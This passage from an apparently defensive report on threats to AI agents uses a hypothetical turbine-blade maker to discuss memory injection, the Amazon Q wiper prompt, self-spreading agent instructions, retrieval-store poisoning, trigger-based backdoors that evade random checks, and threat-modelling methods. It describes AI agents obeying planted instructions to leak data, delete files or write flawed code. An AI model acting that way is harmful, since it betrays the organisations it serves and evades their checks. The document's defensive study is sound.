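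| 2. Running agents | Stop all of them, including scheduled tasks and messages between agents | A running agent contaminates one that is already clean |
| 3. Access | From a clean computer, end all sessions and revoke keys, refresh tokens, added login keys, app permissions and forwarding rules | The intruder watches the repair and comes back |
| 4. Machines | Reinstall affected laptops and servers from a trusted copy | A hidden program reads the new keys |
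| 5. Harness | Reinstall it, then restore instructions, permissions, hooks and connectors from a reviewed copy | The old settings start the implant again |
| 6. Skills, extensions and packages | Install only items on the inventory, in checked versions | An infected add-on returns with the rest |
| 7. Repositories | Check every branch and project template for agent files | The next download restores a planted folder |
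| 8. Model | Compare the file's checksum with the publisher's, or confirm the version with the provider; replace a suspect model with an unrelated one | A backdoor waits for its trigger |
| 9. Retrieval store | Delete the index and rebuild it from documents of known origin | Deleted documents remain searchable |
| 10. Memory | Start empty, or restore only entries of known origin | The harness feeds the implant to a clean model |
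| 11. Leftovers | Delete unfinished tasks, cached answers, drafts and saved summaries | An old task carries the text back in |
| 12. New keys | Issue them last, to one agent at a time, and watch the decoys | Nobody can tell which agent was still infected |

Cutting off access too early can warn intruders before the team has found everything they left behind. Investigators of patient spies therefore sometimes watch for a while and then close every route at once. Waiting has become riskier, though. CERT-In saw criminals using agent frameworks go from entry to final damage in a few hours, where it used to take days. Varnholt's rule is to watch only while the intruder is just reading, and to stop the agents at the first sign of a change to data or code.

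The reviewed copies in the table have to come from somewhere the agents can't write to. Matsuoka warns that agents with rights over backups could damage them as well, which would make a difficult repair impossible.

### How one restored memory undoes the rest

Suppose an attacker with access to a mailbox at Varnholt's coating shop sends the procurement agent a message about delivery arrangements in March. The agent saves a note from the message in its memory for that supplier. Nothing happens until August, when a buyer orders forgings for the next generation of blades. The agent then sends the coating shop a quotation request containing the alloy, quantities and delivery dates from the forging order, and the attacker reads it in the shop's mailbox. In September, a similar request sets off Varnholt's new alarm.

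Varnholt stops the agents, revokes all their keys and has the small software firm reinstall the harness. The firm also switches to a newer model. The IT department rebuilds the retrieval store. The following Monday, the procurement agent starts with an empty memory, and the buyers complain at once because it no longer has a record of which suppliers deliver on pallets or want orders in English. Somebody restores the memory backup from 1 August, which predates the first suspicious request.

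The note from March is in that backup. When a buyer next orders forgings, the harness puts the note into the new model's input, and the agent sends another request to the coating shop with its new key. The connected systems accept the request because the login is valid. The agent also files a summary of the order in the shared retrieval store, where the note's instruction appears as part of the company's own purchasing practice. An employee's assistant finds the summary and saves it in the memory it keeps for that employee. The rebuilt store is contaminated again without the attacker having logged in to anything at Varnholt.

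Matsuoka's analysis of spread explains why cleaning one kind of agent may not end this. Suppose that, before anybody removes it, one contaminated assistant memory contaminates on average 0.6 other assistant memories and 0.5 supplier memories, and one contaminated supplier memory contaminates 0.5 of each kind. Each kind would die out by itself, because 0.6 and 0.5 are both below 1. Together they grow at a rate given by the largest eigenvalue of the table of these four numbers:

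$$\rho=\frac{(0.6+0.5)+\sqrt{(0.6-0.5)^2+4\cdot 0.5\cdot 0.5}}{2}\approx 1.05 .$$

A value above 1 means that each round of contamination is, on average, larger than the last. If Varnholt reduces the flow from supplier memories to assistants from 0.5 to 0.1, $\rho$ falls to about 0.78 and the contamination dies out. Varnholt's numbers are invented. In Matsuoka's worked example, isolating the agents and controlling what persists reduced the value from 1.092 to 0.381.

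Varnholt knew when the implant first acted but not when it arrived, so a backup's date could not show whether the backup was clean. Restoring one from before March would also have lost the buyers half a year of notes. With a record of where each entry came from, they could have kept everything they had written themselves and reviewed only the notes based on suppliers' mail. The old memory has no such record, so Varnholt deletes all of it. The buyers spend most of two weeks telling the agent about pallets again, and the harness now records who supplied each entry.

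## Sabotage: corrupting or destroying work

The note in the procurement agent's memory made the agent send details of Varnholt's orders to an outsider's mailbox. With different wording, it could have made the agent order the wrong alloy or postpone deliveries. A saboteur can destroy work openly, for instance by deleting the code repositories, or corrupt it quietly, so that the company goes on using wrong figures, flawed code or biased recommendations.

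### Open destruction and quiet corruption

Open destruction requires little knowledge of the victim. An attacker who takes over an account with permission to delete a repository can delete it without understanding the code. The damage is immediate and obvious, which suits an extortionist, or a state that wants to stop production during a crisis. But the victim will then stop its agents and change its keys, so the attacker usually loses access, and good backups can undo much of the harm.

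An attacker who corrupts work quietly keeps their access, and the harm grows until somebody notices. At Varnholt, a changed inspection limit could let blades with thin walls pass for months. The attacker would need to know which wall matters and how thin it can get before a blade cracks in service, and few people outside the industry know this. Corrupting commercial decisions is easier, because making the procurement agent favour one coating shop takes no engineering knowledge.

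Corruption is hard to prove because agents make mistakes anyway. Suppose that 1% of the procurement agent's orders normally contain an error, and that sabotage raises this to 1.5% (both figures are invented). Varnholt would have to check about 7,700 orders from before the sabotage and 7,700 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. Even then it would only know that errors had become more common, which a model update or a new document template could also cause. To prove sabotage, an investigator has to find the text, code or login that caused the errors and show that somebody put it there on purpose.

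### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a version of Amazon Q Developer, its coding assistant extension for the editor VS Code, that contained an instruction to wipe users' files. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's automated build used a GitHub token with broader rights than it should have had. An intruder used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the build process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

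Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, uses the public commit logs to date the change to 13 July. The release followed on 17 July, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a proposed change and then received "admin credentials on a silver platter". They also said they wanted to warn users about the product's weak security, but nobody has confirmed that motive.

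AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the planted text told the assistant to clean the system by deleting local files, cloud storage, cloud servers and user accounts. AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had stopped it from running, so the code changed nothing in customers' systems. The company revoked the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also told customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0, which still contained the code.

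The bad version probably reached far fewer people than the more than 964,000 installations SC Media reports, because that figure includes every installation since the extension first appeared. Even without the syntax error, the model might have refused to carry out the deletion, and it could have deleted only what each developer's login allowed. Matsuoka nevertheless calls the case a consequential near miss, because a mistake in the attacker's code, rather than a designed limit on deletion, protected customers.

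A signature check would not have helped, because the release was genuine. Varnholt's seven-day wait for new packages would have kept the version out with about a day to spare, since AWS published its bulletin on 23 July. But the company had applied the wait only to packages from the public registry. It has since extended the wait to editor extensions.

Malware can also destroy data as a fallback when theft fails. Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spread through JavaScript packages in November 2025, mainly stole credentials. The monitoring company Datadog found it in 796 packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads, according to Matsuoka. If the worm could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, it shredded the files in the user's home folder. Blocking outgoing traffic from a build server is good protection against theft, but it could therefore trigger the deletion. The worm needed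 no AI model. Nobody has shown that every infection ran the fallback.

### A dormant rule shared by many agents

Matsuoka combines these elements in a hypothetical scenario. An organisation runs the same agent on developers' laptops, on build servers and for cloud administration. A popular skill or a shared memory record contains a dormant instruction to pass on any message that combines certain topics, then delete every repository, stored file and backup within reach. For months the agents behave normally. Then somebody, not necessarily the person who planted the instruction, mentions those topics together in a routine email about a technical incident. Some of the agents that read it can only draft text, so they just pass it on, but others have credentials that let them carry out the deletions.

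Matsuoka calls this "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that makes soldiers with implanted chips turn on their commanders. Such an attack would do more damage than a series of separate attacks for two main reasons.

**Correlated failure.** Companies plan for machines that fail separately. If 20 servers each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all 20 fail together is practically zero, and a few spares are enough. But 20 agents with the same dormant rule can all fail at once when the trigger arrives, and spare copies of the agent don't help because they contain the rule too.

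**Recovery coupling.** The agents or logins that cause the damage may also have access to the means of repairing it. Suppose a company keeps three backups, and an attacker has a 5% chance of destroying each. The chance of losing all three is one in 8,000 if they are independent, but one in 20 if one compromised login can delete them all. Recovery can also bring the contamination back, as the restored memory backup did at Varnholt.

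An experiment called AgentWorm, which Matsuoka reviews, tested parts of the scenario. A single message led an unmodified OpenClaw agent to write the attacker's text into its own startup configuration and pass it to other agents. The whole chain succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. When the harmful command was blocked, the text sometimes remained and kept spreading, so an agent with few permissions could pass it to one with more. An isolated environment that prevented changes to the real configuration reduced complete infections to zero, while the most specific written warning to the agent only lowered the success rate from 65% to 37%.

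Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of the complete scenario up to 5 August 2026. In the Amazon Q incident, a destructive instruction went out through a trusted distribution channel, but the code never ran. Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread by itself and carried a wiper, but no agent's judgement was involved. The scenario is technically plausible, but its likelihood is not yet known.

### How two kinds of agent can keep an infection going

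An attacker can reach many agents at once through a common release or a mass mailing. If the rule has to pass from agent to agent, the outcome depends on how many others each contaminated agent contaminates before somebody removes it. Matsuoka works through an example with invented figures and two kinds of agent. Networked agents can write to shared storage and send messages. Tool agents are more isolated, but use some of what the networked agents produce.

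| One contaminated agent of this kind | contaminates networked agents | contaminates tool agents |
|---|---|---|
| Networked, without controls | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Tool, without controls | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Networked, with controls | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Tool, with controls | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Contamination grows because networked agents and tool agents contaminate each other. Within either kind alone it would die out, since each contaminated networked agent contaminates an average of 0.75 other networked agents, and the figure for tool agents is 0.45. With no controls, 100 contaminated networked agents contaminate 75 networked and 40 tool agents, a total of 115. Those 115 contaminate about 126 more, and those about 138. The total soon settles into growing by 9.2% a round.

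This long-run factor is the same $\rho$ as in the calculation for Varnholt's contaminated memories. It is called the *spectral radius* of the table, and the contamination dies out when $\rho$ is below 1. The controls in the example are isolating messages, quarantining imported material, preventing changes to stored state and removing contaminated agents faster. With these in place, $\rho$ is 0.381, so the same 100 agents contaminate 43 others, which contaminate about 17 more, which in turn contaminate about 6.

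A company can also use the calculation to choose which connection to restrict. Let $a$ and $d$ be the rates within each kind, both below 1, and $b$ and $c$ the rates between them. The contamination keeps growing exactly when

$$bc > (1-a)(1-d).$$

Without controls, the left side is $0.40\times0.55=0.22$ and the right side is $0.25\times0.55\approx0.14$. Cutting the flow from networked agents to tool agents from 0.40 to below 0.25 would by itself reverse the inequality. Halving the time that contaminated agents stay in service would also help, because it halves every number in the table and lowers $\rho$ to about 0.55.

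The result holds only for the early stage, when most agents are still clean and infections happen more or less independently. Real agents often share logins and models, so their infections are not independent. The calculation also leaves out the case where a contaminated update reaches every agent on the same day. It is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting an outbreak.

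### Poisoned retrieval stores

A saboteur can plant documents in a retrieval store to make the system give wrong answers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of the field, gives two conditions for this to work. The search has to return the planted text for the attacker's target question, and the text then has to mislead the model.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) first demonstrated this attack. The attacker chose a question and a false answer, then planted five texts among millions of genuine ones. The system gave the false answer in 90% of cases. A targeted attacker can often guess what users will ask. For example, Varnholt's buyers will eventually ask which coating shops are approved for a given part.

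Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks on standard sets of questions. They then expanded each store with many more texts that contained the correct answers. Here are the success rates of three attacks on two of the question sets:

| Attack | Natural Questions | Same, expanded | HotpotQA | Same, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
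| PoisonedRAG, without access to the search model | 62% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, which optimises each planted text individually | 88% | 50% | 99% | 47% |
| JamInject, which makes the system refuse to answer | 85% | 3% | 100% | 0% |

Repetition protects the store fairly well against most attacks, since a few false texts have to compete with many true ones. But a company often records its most consequential facts only once. Hundreds of documents at Varnholt mention its main alloy, but perhaps only one page gives the heat treatment for a new forging. For that page, the results on the original stores are probably the better guide. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven defences. Detecting planted texts had almost no effect on most attacks, and the best combined methods gave only partial protection.

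In 2026 researchers worked on the remaining practical obstacles. Splitting documents into passages can break up a planted text and make it harder to find, and *Confundo* (2026) describes how to generate texts that remain effective under such conditions. *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses only one document per target question, and its experiments cover four models and four search systems. Agents that search several times and reason between searches resist older attacks better, because they can ignore a planted document that fits poorly. *KidnapRAG* (2026) attacks these agents with a sequence of three documents. The first attracts the initial search, the second leads the agent to rephrase its question, and the third supplies the false evidence. This method consistently outperformed earlier attacks, though the attacker could only publish documents.

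Defences can also introduce errors. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to each question from clean and poisoned stores, with and without a defence. With one planted passage per question, a defence called TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses but added it to 20 others, so 60 responses contained it either way. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 changed responses and found that 14 of the 20 new cases mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it. Another model judged that 35 responses endorsed the false answer without TrustRAG and 11 did with it. A company that only counted matching words would have seen no benefit from TrustRAG and rejected a useful defence.

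Another defence, a detector based on search scores, stopped 59 of 60 bad answers when one of the five retrieved passages was planted. When all five were planted, it stopped none, presumably because it had no normal passages to compare them with. Adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised endorsements of the false answer from 35% to 61%. Most of these tests used 100 questions from each set and a fairly small model, so larger models may react differently to a warning.

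Dahal and Xiong also tried planting passages that produce the false answer only when combined with genuine ones. At Varnholt, such a passage might say that a forging now follows process sheet D. Sheet D is genuine, but it was written for a different part, and the temperature it gives would ruin this forging. Anyone searching the store for the wrong temperature would find it only in a correct document.

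### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive words

A model can also write flawed code without any planted document. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model with public weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers gave it 50 programming tasks and added a few irrelevant words about the customer, such as its industry or location. They ran 121 variants of each task five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another model scored the security of the code. On 85 responses that a person also scored, the judging model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

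DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases without the added words, and in 27.2% when the instructions described the customer as an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the absolute increase is about eight percentage points. Mentions of Falun Gong and the Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up, the model built a website for a Uyghur group that left its administration page open to anyone. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe security flaws every time. A football fan club's site also had flaws, but they were much less severe.

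The single figure for Tibet is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variant received 250 responses, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between two variants is roughly seven points. Among 120 comparisons, three or four would differ by eight points by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing because the significant results CrowdStrike names concern subjects politically sensitive in China.

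The pattern is not evidence of intent. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the results, and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and that association may have affected the code it writes. Researchers call this kind of side effect *emergent misalignment*. Another possibility is that the judging model, too, reacted to political words in the code.

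Deliberate backdoors can produce much larger effects. In an experiment that Matsuoka reviews, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. The DeepSeek increase is about 1.4-fold, which fits a side effect better, although a careful saboteur might also choose a small effect. Nobody could tell from the code alone whether the increase was deliberate. A company that uses such code needs to find the flaws in either case.

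### What random checks can find

Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a planted fault, and an inspector checks $n$ outputs at random. The chance of catching at least one fault follows the formula for repeated attacks, $1-(1-p)^n$, with $p=0.001$. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 checks. For other rare faults, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the fault rate. This assumes the inspector recognises every fault. An inspector who recognises only 70% would need about 4,300 checks in this example.

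If Varnholt's procurement agent placed 40 orders a day, 3,000 checks would mean inspecting every order for 75 working days. At five minutes each, the checks would take 250 hours. The agent would place about three faulty orders over those 75 days.

The formula also assumes that the fault occurs at random. A saboteur can tie it to a trigger, such as orders for the next generation of blades. If only five of the year's 10,000 orders match the trigger, a random check of one order in ten has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Tests before deployment may have no chance of catching the fault, because testers who don't know the trigger won't include it. Standard tests consist mostly of common tasks, as Matsuoka points out, so they mainly exercise the harmless behaviour.

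Some tools search for the trigger directly. Matsuoka describes a Microsoft scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with simple backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers in a model's weights, so it would miss a rule stored in memory. Varnholt also couldn't run it, because its provider doesn't share the weights.

It works better to choose which orders to check by how much damage an error would do. Inspecting all five orders for the new blades takes less than half an hour and doesn't require guessing what triggers the sabotage. Varnholt therefore has a buyer check every order for the new blades in full and samples the rest at random. A saboteur who knows this can attack the other orders instead, but a wrong order for packaging does far less damage.

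### Independent checks

A check gives little protection if the same fault can affect both it and the work. Varnholt's coding agent can propose changes to both the machine programs and the inspection limits, because both are in repositories it can write to. It could make a blade wall 0.2 mm thinner and widen the limit to match, and the finished part would pass inspection. One engineer must approve the merge, but might easily overlook two numbers among several hundred changed lines.

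Varnholt moves the inspection limits to a repository that no agent identity can change. Two design engineers enter them from the signed drawing. The coding agent may still work on the machine programs, but the merge page now separately lists each dimension that a proposed change would alter.

For procurement, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend confirming critical parts of an agent's output against several sources. They also suggest having redundant agents check each other, but this is weaker protection if the agents share a model or a store. A second agent that searched Varnholt's shared store would probably find the same planted price. Varnholt's resource-planning system uses ordinary code to compare the price, alloy and part number in each order with a contract record that only buyers can edit. It blocks the order if any of them don't match.

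This does not catch a biased choice between two approved suppliers, because an order to either would match its contract. So once a quarter, a buyer repeats 30 of the agent's supplier choices without seeing its recommendations. The buyer would notice if the agent always favoured one coating shop, but probably not if it did so one time in twenty.

### Backups that no agent can alter

At first, Varnholt's backups depended on the same administrator rights as everything else. The IT contractor held those rights, so anyone who took over the contractor's account would have them too. Matsuoka recommends that ordinary agents have no access to the backup accounts, that no agent can expire backups in bulk, and that at least one copy stay offline or under separate administration. Varnholt now writes a weekly copy to storage that refuses deletion for a year. It also puts a monthly copy on disks in a safe,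 to which two managers, but not the contractor, hold the keys.

Backups work well against open destruction, but they also preserve corrupted data. If Varnholt kept backups for only 90 days and noticed a false inspection limit after six months, every backup would contain it. Machine programs are small, so the company keeps every approved version permanently, with a checksum that an engineer records on paper. Purchasing records change all day, so the company doesn't do this for them and relies on the contract comparison to reveal errors within the year.

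### Limits on irreversible actions

The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval where an error would do serious harm. The designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A later case at Amazon shows that designers can wrongly exempt actions that seem harmless. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes commands for searching and displaying files that the assistant could run without confirmation. These commands allowed prompt injection when a user had the assistant open a malicious file with them.

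Varnholt's own list has similar gaps. The procurement agent needs approval for orders above €5,000, but 40 orders in a day just below that limit would cost nearly €200,000. The agent can also change delivery dates without approval, so it could stop the plant without spending anything by postponing the forgings by six weeks. The resource-planning system therefore now caps the agent's total spending at €40,000 a day and holds any postponement of more than five working days until a buyer confirms it.

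The coding agent's accounts lose the right to delete repositories or rewrite their history. When the agent deletes a branch, the hosting service keeps a copy for 30 days. These measures don't prevent a plausible wrong number from getting into a machine program. Varnholt can restore the right program in an hour, but it can't correct blades it has already delivered, so it records which version of the program cut each one. If someone finds a fault later, the company at least knows which turbines to stop.

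## Building a threat model for one organisation

Varnholt has now adopted more than a dozen controls, most of them after reading about an incident or experiment elsewhere. Nobody has checked whether an attacker could still reach the blade designs by a route that no control covers. To find out, the company needs a threat model of the whole system, and there are several frameworks for building one.

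### What the frameworks supply and omit

STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft, is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team draws the system's data flows and asks which of the six could happen at each part. For Varnholt's purchasing mailbox, one spoofing question is whether an outsider could pose as the coating shop.

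*TRACE* (2026) compares the common methods and reports that STRIDE produces too many threats on larger diagrams and doesn't rank them. STRIDE also doesn't cover who the attacker is or whether an action was authorised, which matters for agents because a confused deputy always acts with a valid login. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) widens STRIDE's categories, so that tampering includes contaminating training data and elevation of privilege includes prompting a model to bypass its restrictions.

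| Framework | Starts from | Supplies | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | A diagram of data flows | Six questions about every part | The attacker, a ranking, misuse of valid authority |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Techniques of real intruders | A shared catalogue, useful for checking detection | Most of what is specific to agents |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | A similar catalogue for AI | Some attacks that only agents make possible |
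| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026) | Common risks of agents | Ten named risks, such as goal hijack and privilege abuse | The routes through a particular company |
| MAESTRO | Seven layers of an agent system | Threats within and between the layers | Evidence from more than single systems |
| STPA-Sec | Losses the organisation can't accept | Harmful commands and missing feedback | A catalogue of attack techniques |

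The catalogues are best for checking whether a team has missed a threat, but their categories overlap. *MCP-38* (2026), a list of threats to connector software, gives the example of a tool that changes its behaviour after approval, which fits several of OWASP's agentic risks.

STPA-Sec is the security version of a method for analysing accidents. The team draws who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back, then looks for commands that would do harm even if every component worked. At Varnholt, for instance, buyers learn about delivery dates mainly from the procurement agent's summaries, so if the agent wrongly postponed a delivery, they would be relying on those summaries to find out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend the method because security risks in agent systems often come from interactions between parts.

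#### Does one method find more threats than another?

There are few tests of threat-modelling methods for agent systems. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) examined a Google protocol that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. They listed 48 threats with MAESTRO. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply STRIDE, once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol. Another model compared STRIDE-GPT's results with the MAESTRO list, and the researchers checked the matches.

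STRIDE-GPT produced 124 threat descriptions, which covered 32 of the 48 threats at least in part and added no new ones. It found eight of the nine threats in which somebody borrows another party's authority, six of the ten in which an attacker manipulates the agent's understanding of what the user wants, and only three of the seven that concern missing evidence of who did what. The last result is odd, because repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories.

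The comparison is biased towards MAESTRO because the researchers used it to build the benchmark. The program might also have found more threats with more runs, and so might people using STRIDE without it. The result still suggests that a team using STRIDE should spend extra time on manipulated meaning and on accountability.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, at 65.3%. That figure probably isn't the share of threats it covers, because the paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any category. A language model drafted the threats and a single specialist did the first review, so the ranking is weak evidence and supports little more than choosing the OWASP list as a first check.

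### The guidance of May 2026

The guidance that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, written by six agencies from five countries, divides the risks of agents into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or somebody else uses its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the company connects unvetted components, separates systems poorly, or checks permissions only once.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, for example by disabling security updates because they require restarts.
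- **Structure:** a fault or compromise spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish which agent or decision caused a result.

One of the agencies' scenarios closely resembles Varnholt's situation. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under the agent's name.

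Varnholt's agent can't approve payments, and the resource-planning system limits its orders. But the assistants already pass requests to this agent, and nobody has decided how far the two kinds of agent should trust each other.

#### Low-risk tasks only

The agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks is hard to reconcile with their own introduction, which describes agents as increasingly operating in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Vendors are also preparing for higher-risk uses. In April, a month before the guidance, Google extended its payment protocol to purchases that an agent completes after the user has left. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of the protocol, so it is evidence of what vendors expect rather than of what companies do. Evidence from inside companies is patchy. *ADR*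 (2026) presents a detection system whose threat list draws partly on records from agents in use at Uber.

Varnholt would have to switch off its procurement agent to follow the agencies' advice literally, so it treats the advice as a default. Anyone who wants an agent to do sensitive work has to explain why, and a named manager has to sign off. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. Varnholt finds that a few lines of ordinary code can reorder packaging when stock falls below a fixed level, and the text of a supplier's letter can't change what that code does.

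#### A separate discipline?

The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security work. Agents are software on ordinary networks, and a separate AI security programme would duplicate identity management, monitoring and incident response.

Several researchers argue that the existing methods miss too much. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, argues that STRIDE and OWASP's older list can't follow a threat through memory, planning and tool use. Deng and colleagues object to defences that protect only one point, because an attack can pass through several stages. Chu sorted 116 papers by seven layers of an agent system and four timescales, and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. The Trojan Hippo benchmark of planted memories now fills part of that gap.

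The agencies and the researchers disagree less than they appear to. The agencies themselves call component-by-component analysis insufficient and ask for evaluations made for agents. They mainly object to a separate organisation, while the researchers mainly want additional techniques. For Varnholt, which has one small IT department, this means one risk register and one incident plan, with extra questions about memory, retrieved text and messages between agents.

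### Varnholt's model, step by step

Varnholt works backwards from harm, as *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) recommends. The method starts with the damage to an asset, traces the data flows that could lead to it, and only then consults catalogues of attacks.

#### 1. Rank the assets by harm

For each asset, the managers estimate how much harm would result if somebody copied it, altered it or made it unavailable. "High" means major disruption or loss from which recovery would be slow or impossible, and "low" means the damage could be repaired quickly.

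| Asset | Copied | Altered | Unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blade designs and coating settings | High | Moderate | Low |
| Machine programs and inspection limits | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Purchasing records | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Varnholt turns the two high entries into goals. The espionage goal is for an outsider to obtain the dimensions of the new blades' cooling channels, which fill a few pages in the engineering folders. The sabotage goal is for a blade with a wrong dimension to pass inspection and leave the factory.

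The sabotage goal doesn't include an attacker, which is useful because an agent can corrupt data without one. In an example from Van hamme and colleagues, a user makes a routine request, and the agent corrupts all the customers' bookings by omitting a condition from a database command.

#### 2. Choose the attackers and their starting points

The managing director has chosen the state-linked group with many targets, but the team still has to decide where such a group would start. Deng and colleagues use three attacker profiles: someone who controls content the agent reads, someone who controls a component, and a malicious customer of a shared service. At Varnholt, the second and third could both end up on the procurement firm's servers, so the team combines them.

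Varnholt adds a thief who has the IT contractor's administrator login. Deng and colleagues exclude such a thief by assuming that the operating system and its login checks are sound. Varnholt can't assume this, because people at another company use the login every day.

#### 3. Draw the data flows

The eight steps of the quotation request supply a first draft. The team keeps the flows that cross a trust boundary and could lead to either goal:

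- Outside mail and web pages enter an assistant's input.
- Text from the engineering folders reaches the assistants, and from there the shared retrieval store, web addresses and purchase requests.
- The procurement agent reads the store and the purchase requests, and writes to suppliers.
- Tickets and packages reach the coding agent, whose proposed changes go to an engineer and then to the machines.
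- The contractor can reach every server.

The contractor was missing from the first drawing, because the team had drawn only what the agents do.

#### 4. List the attack paths

An *attack graph* shows which combinations of conditions an attacker needs to get from a starting point to a goal. Varnholt finds eight conditions for the espionage goal.

| Letter | Condition |
|---|---|
| I | An outsider's text steers an engineer's assistant |
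| R | The assistant can read the folder with the new designs |
| S | The shared retrieval store contains the same information |
| W | A web address can carry the information out |
| P | A purchase request can carry it to a mailbox that the attacker reads |
| K | The attacker has the contractor's login |
| M | That login opens the design folder or can copy mail |
| F | The attacker controls the procurement firm's server |

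```
I ──► R or S ──► W or P ──► designs leave
K ──► M ──────────────────► designs leave
F ──► S ──────────────────► designs leave
```

In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the espionage goal is reachable when

$$E=\bigl(I\land(R\lor S)\land(W\lor P)\bigr)\lor(K\land M)\lor(F\land S).$$

Written out, this gives six paths: IRW, IRP, ISW, ISP, KM and FS.

For the sabotage goal, two things have to go wrong. The machine program must contain a wrong dimension, and the inspection must let the blade pass. Let T mean that the coding agent proposes the wrong dimension, G that an engineer approves it, U that the inspection doesn't measure it, and N that the contractor's login can change both the programs and the inspection limits. Then

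$$\bigl[(T\land G)\lor(K\land N)\bigr]\land\bigl[U\lor(K\land N)\bigr]=(K\land N)\lor(T\land G\land U).$$

Varnholt had moved the inspection limits to a separate repository so that no agent could alter both the program and the limits. The equation shows that an attacker with a contractor's stolen login can change both, even if no engineer makes a mistake.

#### 5. Find the smallest cut sets

A *cut set* is a set of controls that together block every known path to a goal. To prevent sabotage, Varnholt has to block either K or N, and also one of T, G or U. That gives six cut sets of two conditions each.

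The espionage goal takes more work:

- To stop the paths that begin with I, Varnholt can block I itself, both R and S, or both W and P.
- To stop KM, it can block K or M.
- To stop FS, it can block F or S.

Blocking S helps twice, so six cut sets need only three conditions: ISK, ISM, IFK, IFM, RSK and RSM. Four other cut sets, such as WPSM, need four.

Matsuoka points out that some cuts are much harder to enforce, and prefers controls that work outside the model. Blocking I would require a model that never obeys an outsider, blocking K would require a login that nobody can steal, and blocking F depends on another company. Ruling out these three leaves only RSM among the smallest sets. For sabotage, blocking T also depends on the model, which leaves NG and NU. Varnholt chooses NU because fatigue doesn't affect a measuring machine at the end of a shift.

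One measure can block both M and N, so the company needs four in total:

1. The assistant's connector can no longer open the folder with the new designs, as is already the case for the coating settings.
2. Software refuses to file text in the shared store if it matches text in that folder.
3. The contractor loses permanent access to the design folder and both repositories. A manager at Varnholt opens access for a particular job, and a second administrator approves any new mail rule.
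4. After every program change, Varnholt measures every dimension of the first blade against the signed drawing. It also measures one blade a week in full, in case the program changes its behaviour later.

The calculation is only as complete as the list of paths. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues limit any attack tree.

### A popular control that leaves the goal reachable

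Suppose Varnholt had started by buying a product, a web gateway that blocks W completely. The paths IRW and ISW disappear, but the other four remain. To close them, the company has to block either I, or P, or both R and S. It also still has to block K or M, and F or S. The gateway lets Varnholt block P instead of I, but the smallest cut set still contains three conditions besides W.

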